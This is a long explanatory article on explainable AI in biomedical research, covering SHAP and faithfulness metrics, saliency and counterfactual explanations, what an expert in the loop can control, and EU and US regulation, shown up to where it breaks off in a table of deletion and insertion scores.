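# Explainable AI with an expert in the loop in biomedical research: human control, overreliance and the reporting of faithfulness

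## AI models in patient-related biology and the explanations they come with

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that aims to give people information about why an AI model produced a particular output. Biomedical researchers use it with models that learn from past patients' data (gene measurements, DNA sequences, tissue slides, scans) and then predict something about a new patient or sample. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to see how they produced an output, so researchers attach this information, called an explanation, to the output. They hope that an expert in the loop, a specialist who reviews the outputs and can reject or correct them before use, will then catch the model's mistakes.

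### Three common uses

Tumours with the same name can differ in which genes are active, and this difference can matter for treatment. A subtype classifier takes a sample's gene-expression values, which record how active each gene is, and returns a probability for each subtype. The classifier in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Glioma Subtype Classification and Survival Prediction*, for instance, sorts gliomas, a family of brain tumours, into astrocytomas, glioblastomas and oligodendrogliomas. A pathologist may want only the predicted subtype, but a laboratory researcher often cares more about which genes the prediction depended on, because those genes are candidates for a diagnostic test or further experiments.

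Geneticists have a different problem, which is that every person carries tens of thousands of variants, small alterations in the DNA, that affect how cells build proteins, and only a few are likely to cause disease. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* describes popEVE, a model that scores each variant in a patient's genome by how likely it is to cause disease. The scores can be compared between genes, so a clinician with an undiagnosed patient can start with the highest-scoring variants. The developers ran popEVE on about 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders, and the institute reports that the analysis led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases.

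More than 98 per cent of human genetic variation lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model for studying this variation. The model takes one million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 series of laboratory measurements along them, such as gene activity in a given tissue. To score a variant, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compares the two predictions.

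Such scores are easy to overinterpret. CADD, one of the most widely used, estimates how damaging a variant is. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* distinguishes this from the probability that the variant makes a patient ill. Diagnostic laboratories can treat a score as one piece of evidence among several. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* uses AlphaMissense, another variant-scoring model, in this way, alongside laboratory assays and clinical data.

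The remaining use is image classification. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, trained classifiers on digitised slides of stained tumour tissue. One predicts whether a bowel cancer has high microsatellite instability, a molecular sign of faulty DNA repair that otherwise requires a separate laboratory test to detect. In cross-validation it reached a mean AUC of 0.73, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen positive patient above a randomly chosen negative one 73 per cent of the time (guessing gives 50). Its likely users are pathologists and cancer researchers. Radiologists use similar models on scans, for example to estimate from a chest CT the probability that a nodule is malignant.

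### Why nobody can simply read the model

Developers can inspect every number in these models, but that does little to help them understand a prediction. The software of Žigutytė and colleagues cuts each slide into small square tiles and condenses each tile into 512 numbers, none of which corresponds to a feature pathologists have a name for. A second network then weighs the tiles against one another and produces a single prediction for the patient. Someone could trace all of these calculations and still not know whether the shape of the glands affected the prediction.

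*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) lists three properties that would make a model transparent. Simulatability means that a person could work through the whole computation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that training on the same data always arrives at the same solution. Deep learning models pass data through many layers of learned transformations and generally have none of these properties. For example, two training runs on the same patients' data can produce different models.

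An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Logistic regression is the standard example. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, so readers can inspect the weights directly. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* explains a logistic regression by its weights and a small neural network by a post hoc method. Both approaches ranked the same three blood measurements highest, two of which are markers of inflammation.

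The logistic regression was also the best-performing model in that study, so using an interpretable model did not reduce performance there. Researchers disagree about how far this applies elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues write that interpretable models may predict less well, while Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, report that researchers increasingly contest this trade-off. A short table of blood values suits a simple model better than a tissue slide does, because a slide has millions of pixels and no ready list of named inputs. Even a linear model is hard to interpret when it has a weight for each of several thousand genes, because no one can keep that many in mind.

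### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Post hoc explanations of gene-based models are mostly feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the model's output. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture when each partner's contribution depends on who else has joined, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted his solution to AI models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

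A model with three genes is enough to show how it works. Let A, B and C each be off (0) or on (1), and let a patient's risk score be

f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(A,B) + 0.2·C

The term max(A,B) equals 1 if at least one of A and B is on, so once one is on, turning on the other adds nothing. A patient with all three genes on scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. A patient with all three off scores 0.1, which is the baseline for measuring contributions. The method has to divide the difference of 0.7 among the three genes.

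The method starts from the baseline, switches the genes on one at a time, and records how much the score rises at each step. Because the result depends on the order, the method repeats this for every order and takes the average.

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
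| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.20** |

The general formula does the same bookkeeping without listing the orders. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For gene A the groups are: nobody (weight 1/3, gain 0.5), B alone (1/6, gain 0), C alone (1/6, gain 0.5), and B with C (1/3, gain 0). That again makes 0.25.

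This patient's score is 0.7 higher than that of a patient with every gene off. A accounts for 0.25 of the difference, B for 0.25 and C for 0.20. Switching off A alone would not lower the score, despite A's value of 0.25, because B is still on. Switching off both A and B would lower it by 0.5. A different model that added 0.25 for A and 0.25 for B would produce the same three values for this patient, so a researcher cannot tell from the values alone whether the two genes' effects add up or the genes substitute for each other. The values also describe only the formula f, not whether gene A has anything to do with the disease.

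The choice of baseline can change how the genes rank. SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction over a reference population. If each of the three genes is on in half the population, independently of the others, the average score is 0.575. The same calculation then gives A and B 0.0625 each and C 0.10, so C moves from last place to first even though the model and the patient have not changed.

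Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of splitting a prediction into a sum of shares that meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a model changes so that the input contributes as much or more in every combination. They also asked people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to divide credit in small puzzles. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly and earned a joint $5, a sum set by the best individual score. The Shapley split is $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. But these were members of the public explaining a rule they already understood, so their task differed from that of a biologist faced with an opaque classifier.

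Every added gene doubles the number of groups, and 20 genes already make about a million, so the exact calculation soon becomes impossible with real data. SHAP software therefore estimates the values, often by assuming that inputs vary independently. Expression data fit that assumption poorly because genes that work together tend to be active together.

Researchers also average SHAP values over many patients to rank inputs for a model as a whole. *Explainable computational framework for subtype classification and biomarker identification* does this for head and neck cancer, ranking genes by their average absolute SHAP value. In the glioma study, the gene *NOX4* ranked first, with more influence on the predictions of astrocytoma and glioblastoma than on those of oligodendroglioma.

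DNA sequences allow a more direct form of attribution, called in silico mutagenesis. Avsec and colleagues replaced each letter in a region with every alternative in turn and recorded how AlphaGenome's prediction changed. Around one segment of the gene *U2SURP*, the influential letters formed recognisable splicing signals, the short sequences that mark where a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA.

### Maps, altered images, similar cases and written reasons

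Because a single pixel means little to a radiologist, the most common explanation of an image model's output is a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the regions with most influence on the output. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making saliency maps from convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for, say, "nodule" responds to small changes in each grid, adds the grids together with those responses as weights, and stretches the sum over the original image. On a chest CT, the radiologist sees a warm-coloured patch over the influential region. The patch does not show whether the model responded to the region's density, its outline or something irrelevant that happens to be there.

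To address this gap, Žigutytė and colleagues used counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for the model to give a different output. Their system, MoPaDi, takes the 512 numbers for one tile, shifts them in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the opposite class, and uses an image generator to draw the tile that matches the new numbers. Repeating this with larger shifts gives a short series of pictures in which, for example, tumour gradually turns into healthy bowel lining. Three pathologists and a trainee compared the first and last pictures in 30 such series. As tumour became normal tissue, the abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth disappeared, and cells appeared that resembled goblet cells, which produce mucus in a healthy bowel.

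The same group used a small Shapley calculation to test whether their microsatellite classifier responded to tissue structure or to the colour of the stain, which varies between laboratories. For each pair of original and altered tiles, they made two hybrids, one with only the new stain and one with only the new structure, and divided the change in score between the two causes. Structure accounted for most of the change. They describe the division as approximate because software cannot separate stain from structure perfectly. They present the altered images as evidence about the classifier and do not imply that the changes shown cause cancer. The images also come from a second AI model, whose own biases in generating images may affect them.

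Some systems explain a prediction by retrieving similar cases. A mammography tool might show a new image beside five earlier ones with known biopsy results. Typically, the software converts each image into a list of numbers and retrieves the stored cases with the closest lists. Radiologists already compare new cases with ones they remember, so they are comfortable with this format, but similar numbers may reflect a shared make of scanner as easily as a shared disease. Aktas and colleagues advise users to check whether the stored cases represent the patients they treat. They also describe prototype-based models, which score a new image by its resemblance to a set of learned examples, so the comparison is part of the prediction rather than an explanation added afterwards.

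Written explanations are the newest form. A vision-language model, which accepts an image and returns text, can report that a chest X-ray suggests pneumonia and give a cloudy area in the lower right lung as the reason. The model generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, and it need not describe how the model reached the diagnosis. Aktas and colleagues note that such text may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They want separate checks of its clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The patient may well have pneumonia, and the cloudy area may well be there, even if the prediction depended on something else in the image.

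## What the expert in the loop is supposed to do

The phrase "expert in the loop" could mean several different jobs for a pathologist who receives a prediction and a heatmap. An explanation that is good enough for one job can be useless for another.

### Five jobs

The expert's most ordinary job is to check a finding. If a classifier trained on tumour samples produces an explanation that ranks one gene far above the rest, the researcher needs to know whether the result is real or an artefact of the data. *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence* (Goh, Polster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. AI can write the code for such a study, but somebody still has to notice that a cluster of new hits beside a known one may only reflect the same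 signal, since people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. They also have to check that a difference between patients and controls isn't simply due to ancestry. Researchers who got ancestry wrong have published false associations that later needed correction or retraction.

Experts are also supposed to catch shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data without being signs of the disease. Laboratories process samples in batches, and each batch leaves small traces in the measurements. If most of the cancer samples were processed in March and most of the healthy ones in June, a model can score well by detecting these traces instead of signs of cancer. Goh and colleagues want the bioinformatician to notice when a classifier depends on housekeeping genes, which are active in nearly every cell. Their measured activity reveals little about a particular disease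 but can differ between batches.

Once the expert has found a shortcut, she may be able to correct the model. She can drop the suspect inputs, fix wrong labels or ask for samples from another hospital, and then have the model retrained. Her correction can help or harm patients she will never see.

In drug research, the expert's job is often to choose what to test in the laboratory. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* presents TxGNN, a model that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for other diseases. Its explanation is a path of biomedical concepts linking the disease to the drug. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of its predictions. Twelve were accurate, so anyone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time. *molIEreVIS* describes similar tools, including HypoChainer, which lets the expert question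 a language model about the rationale for a candidate. A poor choice wastes months of laboratory work, but the experiment will usually reveal the mistake.

A clinician making a decision about a patient has no such experiment to rely on. She may have only a few minutes, she sees one case at a time, and a mistake can harm the patient.

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on which of these jobs the expert is doing. To catch a shortcut or correct a model, she has to know what the model computed, and an unfaithful explanation leads her to fix the wrong thing. Faithfulness matters less when she is choosing a gene for an experiment, because a gene that does drive the disease is a useful tip even if the explanation misdescribes the model. Decisions about a patient fall in between, because the clinician mainly wants to know whether the output is right and uses the model's reasons as evidence.

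### Power to change the outcome

An expert can formally hold any of these jobs and still have no effect. For example, two radiologists might both receive a model's estimate that a lung nodule is malignant. The first can reject the estimate, order another scan and report the failure to the people who maintain the model. The second finds forty estimates in a queue at the end of the day, each with a box to tick. Ticking the box makes her responsible for the output, even though she has no decision to make. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a specialist complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once someone is looking.

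One rough way to tell these arrangements apart is to count how many outputs the expert changed and how many of those changes were right. If the expert changed nothing, the model's outputs may all have been correct, or the expert may have approved them without checking.

To disagree with a model, an expert needs the authority to do so, enough time, and some reason to think the model is wrong. Explanations can supply only the reason. A hospital that buys an explainable model but leaves its experts with too many cases to review properly has not given them control.

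### The argument in four premises

Suppose the expert does have the authority and the time. The argument that explanations then keep her in control depends on four premises:

1. The explanation reflects what the model computed.
2. The expert can tell a sound explanation, whose reasons would justify the output, from an unsound one.
3. The expert then follows the good outputs and rejects the bad ones.
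4. The expert knows when premise 1 fails.

Control fails if any of them fails. Take a slide classifier like the one for microsatellite instability in the previous section. Suppose most of the positive slides in its training data came from one hospital, which stains its tissue darker, and the model has learned to respond to the dark stain. A pathologist now reviews a dark slide that the model calls positive, although the patient's tumour is negative.

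If premise 1 fails, the heatmap might highlight the glands even though the colour produced the score. The pathologist sees that the glands are abnormal, as expected in a tumour, and approves the output. If premise 2 fails, the heatmap correctly marks the darkest areas, but she thinks the model is responding to the immune cells that happen to be there. Premise 3 can fail even when she understands that the stain produced the score. She may still approve the output because the score is 0.95 and the model has been right all week. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output because its explanation looks odd. Researchers have tested premise 3 far more than the others, mostly with clinicians.

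Premise 4 matters because no known post hoc method is faithful in every case. If the pathologist knows that this particular heatmap is unreliable, she can ignore it and judge the slide without it. She loses the benefit of an explanation but isn't harmed. If she doesn't know, she is worse off than with no explanation, because the heatmap gives her a reason to believe a wrong answer.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is wrong about 100 patients, each time for a bad reason. The explanation reveals the bad reason in 90 cases, the expert recognises it in 80 per cent of those 90, and she acts on 90 per cent of the resulting 72, which stops about 65 errors. Each success rate is fairly high, yet about 35 errors still reach patients, ten of them with a misleading explanation.

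The premises also do not establish that an output with a bad reason is wrong, or that one with a good reason is correct. A model that relies on stain colour will be right about many patients from the hospitals in its training data, and a model that uses exactly the right cells can still classify them incorrectly. An expert who rejects every output with a bad reason will therefore reject some correct answers. This loss is acceptable for a researcher studying biology, because a correct answer based on stain colour teaches her nothing, but a clinician treating a patient may disagree.

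### Editing a patient's protein network

Most explanations are static, and the expert looks at them and makes up her mind. *CLARUS* (Metsch, Saranti and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that lets her do more. It works with protein interaction networks, in which each node is a protein, or the gene that codes for it, and each edge joins two proteins that interact. Every patient has a network with their own measurements at the nodes. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, then combines all the nodes into one prediction.

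On the *CLARUS* website, the user chooses one of the developers' datasets and explores a patient's network. Genes and interactions have relevance scores from explanation methods such as GNNExplainer, which looks for a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the prediction. She can then delete or add nodes and edges, guided by the scores or by what she knows about the biology. After editing, she either gets a new prediction for the edited network or retrains the model on the edited data. Retraining needs a lot of computing power, so the interface sends it to graphics processors at GWDG, the Göttingen computing centre that hosts the platform.

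Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.90 probability of having an aggressive cancer, and one gene has by far the highest relevance score. The expert deletes the gene and runs the model again, and the probability drops to 0.88.

The relevance score may be wrong, or the gene's neighbours may carry the same information, like genes A and B in the formula of the previous section. She can test the second explanation by deleting the neighbours too. It is also possible that a network with a gene missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, in which case the model's output means little. This possibility is harder to deal with because deleting more genes can't settle it.

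Even so, the new prediction has an advantage over the relevance score because it comes from the model itself, not from a second program, so the expert observes the model's behaviour directly. This gives her at least some means of noticing that an explanation doesn't fit the model, which the fourth premise requires her to do and a static heatmap doesn't help her do.

Deleting a node on a screen teaches the expert about the model. Switching off a gene in a cell is different because other proteins may compensate. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* treats such edits as leads for the laboratory, because if an interaction between two proteins is decisive for the prediction, a researcher can try disrupting that interaction in an experiment. Good edits are hard to find because the number of possible combinations is enormous and many make no biological sense.

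Retraining gives the expert the most power and needs the most caution. If she removes an interaction because it was an artefact of one laboratory's method, the retrained model should improve. If she removes it because it contradicts what she believes, the next explanation will probably match her belief, and she may take that as confirmation. Nothing on the screen distinguishes these two cases, but patient data that was not used in the editing could.

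*CLARUS* describes the platform as a prototype and as the first to offer both prediction and retraining after a user's edits. It is not known whether experts catch more errors with it. In her doctoral thesis, *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine*, Metsch (2025) writes that usability studies are still needed to find out how effective it is in real settings.

### Transplanting parts of a heart scan

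Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) did show their tool, *MiMICRI*, to experts, but only to two. It applies the same what-if idea to MRI films of the beating heart. The team trained a network to predict high blood pressure using scans of 23,043 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The network was fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.65.

Software first outlines three parts of each heart: the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscular wall around it, and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user picks a patient, one or more parts to replace, and a donor for whom the model made the opposite prediction. The user can restrict donors to people of similar age. The program replaces the chosen parts with the donor's and runs the model on the result. If the prediction flips, the replaced parts must have caused the change, since the rest of the scan is the same.

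Guo and colleagues tried this on 100 scans, 21 of which had a prediction of high blood pressure. They swapped parts in both directions between each of these 21 scans and each of the other 79, using all seven combinations of the three parts, which made 23,226 images (21 × 79 × 2 × 7). The more parts they replaced, the more often the prediction flipped. Replacing the muscular wall alone never flipped it.

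This is strange, because a thickened wall is one of the first things a cardiologist looks for in severe high blood pressure. Either the model did not use the wall, which would be a serious fault, or something was wrong with the images.

A paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist who works on heart imaging discussed the tool with the team in three online meetings of about an hour each. The cardiologist accepted the idea behind the tool but objected to the pasted scans, because "that's not what a real person looks like". The wall encloses the cavity, so changing the shape of one also changes the other. Guo and colleagues think the impossible hearts in these scans are the more likely cause of the strange result, and they warn that an explanation can itself be a source of error.

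They may be right about the cause, but a model with an AUC of 0.65 could easily have missed the wall as well, and the swaps cannot show which explanation is correct. The result that looked reassuring is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues take the rising number of flips as a sign that the model had learned real links between the heart and blood pressure, but the flips could also have increased because replacing more parts makes a scan less natural, which alone can change a model's answer.

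Still, the cardiologist caught a fault that the software had missed. The team had already run the outlining program on a sample of the pasted scans, and it found the heart parts in the right places, so the images passed that check. He spotted the fault because the explanation was a picture of a heart, which he is trained to read. His training would have helped much less with an error in a column of SHAP values. He also raised the possibility that the model might rely on a shortcut, such as fat under the skin of the chest or abdomen, in which case it would hardly matter which part of the heart the team replaced.

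Guo and colleagues suggest that subject experts may be more cautious about explanations than the data scientists in an earlier study, who were quick to rationalise whatever they saw. But their evidence comes from a demonstration with only two people, one of them a data scientist, and neither had a patient to treat or a deadline to meet.

### Causability and the last line of defence

CLARUS and MiMICRI both let experts put what-if questions to a model, as Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist and co-author of the CLARUS paper, had called for in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (2021). An expert might ask, for example, what the model would predict if the cells on a slide were slightly bigger. His reasons for having a human in the loop are that the expert adds knowledge the model lacks, the model extends what the expert can do, and society has ethical and legal reasons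 to keep a person in control. He adds that a human in the loop helps only sometimes.

Holzinger calls what an explanation should achieve "causability". Just as usability covers measurements of how good a product is to use, causability covers measurements of how good an explanation is for the person who receives it. Holzinger and four co-authors defined it in 2019 as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a specified context of use. Causability is a property of the human, while explainability is a property of the AI system. A heatmap can be technically flawless and still have low causability if the radiologist cannot work out what it means.

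The notion helps with the second premise, since an expert who doesn't understand an explanation can hardly judge whether it is sound. It helps little with the first, because a heatmap may give a pathologist a clear and satisfying causal explanation even though the model computed something else. Holzinger does list fidelity, another word for faithfulness, among the properties researchers should examine, but they have to measure it separately.

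He also proposes a check that does not require explaining the complicated model. Experts write down how they would reach the decision themselves, and researchers turn this into a decision tree that serves as a benchmark for the model's reliability. When the tree and the model disagree, someone investigates. Because the tree contains only the features that experts already use, a disagreement may mean that the model is wrong or that it has detected something the experts missed.

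Goh and colleagues, writing about bioinformaticians, call the expert the last line of defence. They accept that explanation methods can be unstable from one run to the next and can amount to after-the-fact rationalisation, but argue that these weaknesses make the expert indispensable. Since nobody can take an explanation at face value, someone who knows the biology has to question it. In their view, the expert should ask whether the highlighted features make biological sense, whether the apparent relationship holds when something in the system changes, and whether it fits what researchers already know.

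They condense this into a minimum standard a laboratory should meet before acting on any result. The laboratory identifies the most influential features and checks that they are biologically plausible, tests the model on at least one group of patients from elsewhere, and reports a measure of confidence or uncertainty with every prediction.

Most laboratories would do better if they followed this list, but two of its three items concern the model's performance and would work just as well without an explanation. The third tests whether the explanation is believable. A rationalisation would also give a believable list of genes, so the bioinformatician will pass it. Her knowledge of biology can't tell her what the model computed, so she has to test the model, for example by changing the supposedly important genes and seeing whether the prediction changes. Goh and colleagues ask for perturbation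 tests elsewhere in the article but leave them out of the minimum standard. They also give only their opinion of what experts should do, without measuring how often experts succeed.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and the triage of emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and diagnostic tests. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital, who uses it.

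The Act's requirements do not apply to many researchers who use explanations of gene and tissue models. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A glioma classifier that a university group uses only to look for interesting genes needs no human oversight under the Act. If a company sells the same classifier to hospitals for diagnosis, the exemption no longer applies.

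Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers of high-risk systems be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, what the system can do to provide information "relevant to explain its output" (SpringLex, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but Article 13 does not require the provider to state how accurate the explanations are.

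The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. Under the Act, they must also be able to decide against using it in a particular case, override or reverse its output, and stop it. These last powers distinguish the first radiologist with the lung nodule from the second.

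The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen but has no say over how many cases the hospital puts in the queue. Overseers who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it.

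Article 14 is vague about explanations. Overseers should interpret the output with regard to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which the article does not specify. A provider could therefore supply saliency maps that nobody has compared with the model's behaviour. The text does not require any test of faithfulness, although a strict regulator might argue that a system's "limitations" include the unreliability of its explanations.

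Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a law firm's copy of the provision, limits this right to decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. A patient whose cancer diagnosis involved a model that is high-risk only as a medical device has no such right under this article. Where the right applies, the deployer must give the affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer can do this without explaining what happened inside the model.

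Few of these duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which include most diagnostic software. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the article depends on a category of systems for which the main obligations don't begin until the end of 2027.

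American law takes a different approach, which depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from that category, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, which rules out slide classifiers and nodule detectors, however good their explanations are. Software that does not meet every condition is still legal, but the FDA treats it as a device.

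The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that clinicians be given what they need for an independent review. This includes a plain-language account of the software's logic or methods, the data behind it and the studies that validated it, together with relevant information about the patient and any known gaps, such as missing inputs. A clinician with this material can often reach her own conclusion from the patient's data and the medical evidence, which gives her more control than inspecting a heatmap. But most of the material describes the software in general and cannot explain why it produced this output for this patient. If a developer fills that gap with a post hoc explanation, the guidance does not recommend proving that the explanation is faithful, so the clinician may be reviewing something other than the actual basis of the recommendation.

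## Faithfulness: what it means and how it is measured

Tests of faithfulness start from much the same definition. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language software, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Nobody can observe that process in a form people would recognise, so researchers measure a proxy, usually how the output changes when they change the input. They developed most of these tests on photographs and texts rather than patients' data, and none of the tests needs an expert's opinion. A regulator who wanted evidence that an explanation is faithful would have to choose among many tests, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation.

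### Neighbouring properties

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of a classifier that read articles about clinical trials and predicted whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome. People, including doctors, had marked the passages that contained the evidence. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that determine how much each word counts, matched these passages far better than an attribution based on gradients did (0.51 against 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match). But deleting the words with the highest attention weights left the classifier's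 confidence almost unchanged on average, while deleting those with the highest gradients lowered it by about five percentage points. By this test, the attention weights were less faithful even though they matched the human-marked evidence better. The classifier performed poorly, so we can conclude little from these results about attention in general.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation less convincing and would catch more errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

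Explanation correctness is whether an explanation's claims about the patient or the biology are true. The written explanation in the first section gave a cloudy area in the lung as the reason for suspecting pneumonia. It would be correct but unfaithful if the cloudy area was there but the model had responded to something else.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and wrong about the biology. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo et al., 2025) distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the data or the world. For the cancer classifier from the previous section, which detects traces of the March batch, a faithful explanation would rank a housekeeping gene first, even though the gene has no role in the disease. This ranking would mislead a researcher looking for a drug target, but it would help a researcher find the fault in the classifier.

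Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure its opposite, which they call max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In this formula, x is the patient's data, y is any slightly altered version within a distance r, and Φ is the explanation of model f for a given input. The formula gives the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the data can cause. A program that returned the genes *IDH1*, *TP53* and *EGFR* for every glioma patient would score 0, the best possible score, but its lists would be useless as explanations of the classifier. Conversely, if a model's output changes abruptly when one measurement crosses a threshold, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly as well.

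### Removing the top-ranked genes

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness with two subtractions. Let f be the model's score for the class it predicted, and let R be the inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

If the prediction depends on the inputs in R, removing them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those inputs are enough for the prediction, keeping only them should barely change the score, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

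The three-gene model from the first section, f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(A,B) + 0.2·C, gave 0.8 for a patient with all three genes on. SHAP ranked C last when the baseline had every gene off and first when the baseline was the average patient. A and B tie in both rankings, so putting A before B is arbitrary. The two rankings score as follows:

| | A, B, C | C, A, B | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top gene | 0 | 0.2 | C, A, B |
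| Comprehensiveness, top two genes | 0.5 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
| Sufficiency, top gene | 0.2 | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Sufficiency, top two genes | 0.2 | 0 | C, A, B |

With one gene removed, the ranking A, B, C scores 0 for comprehensiveness because B is still on. With two removed, A and B are both off, and this ranking scores better than the other. The better-scoring ranking changes with the cut-off because A and B can substitute for each other. Co-expressed genes, which tend to be active together, can cause the same problem in real data, since a model may get the same information from either. At both cut-offs, the ranking that scores better on sufficiency is the one that scores worse on comprehensiveness.

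DeYoung and colleagues sometimes use a single cut-off, set to the average amount of text that people marked. They also average over several cut-offs, removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn. In the three-gene example, averaging comprehensiveness over one and two genes gives 0.25 for A, B, C and 0.20 for C, A, B. They also score random rankings for comparison. Random rankings of the three genes would average 0.18, so C, A, B is barely better than chance by this measure.

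Deletion and insertion curves use every cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them for saliency maps. To draw a deletion curve, software removes pixels from the image in order of importance and records the model's probability after each step. If the important pixels really come first, the curve drops early, so a small area under it is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so the curve should rise early and a large area is good. With n steps, and f₀, f₁, …, fₙ for the scores along the way, the area is

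area = (1/n) · Σ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2, for k = 1 to n

A third ranking of the genes, A, C, B, is useful here.

| Ranking | Scores as genes go off | Deletion area (low is good) | Scores as genes come on | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.55 |
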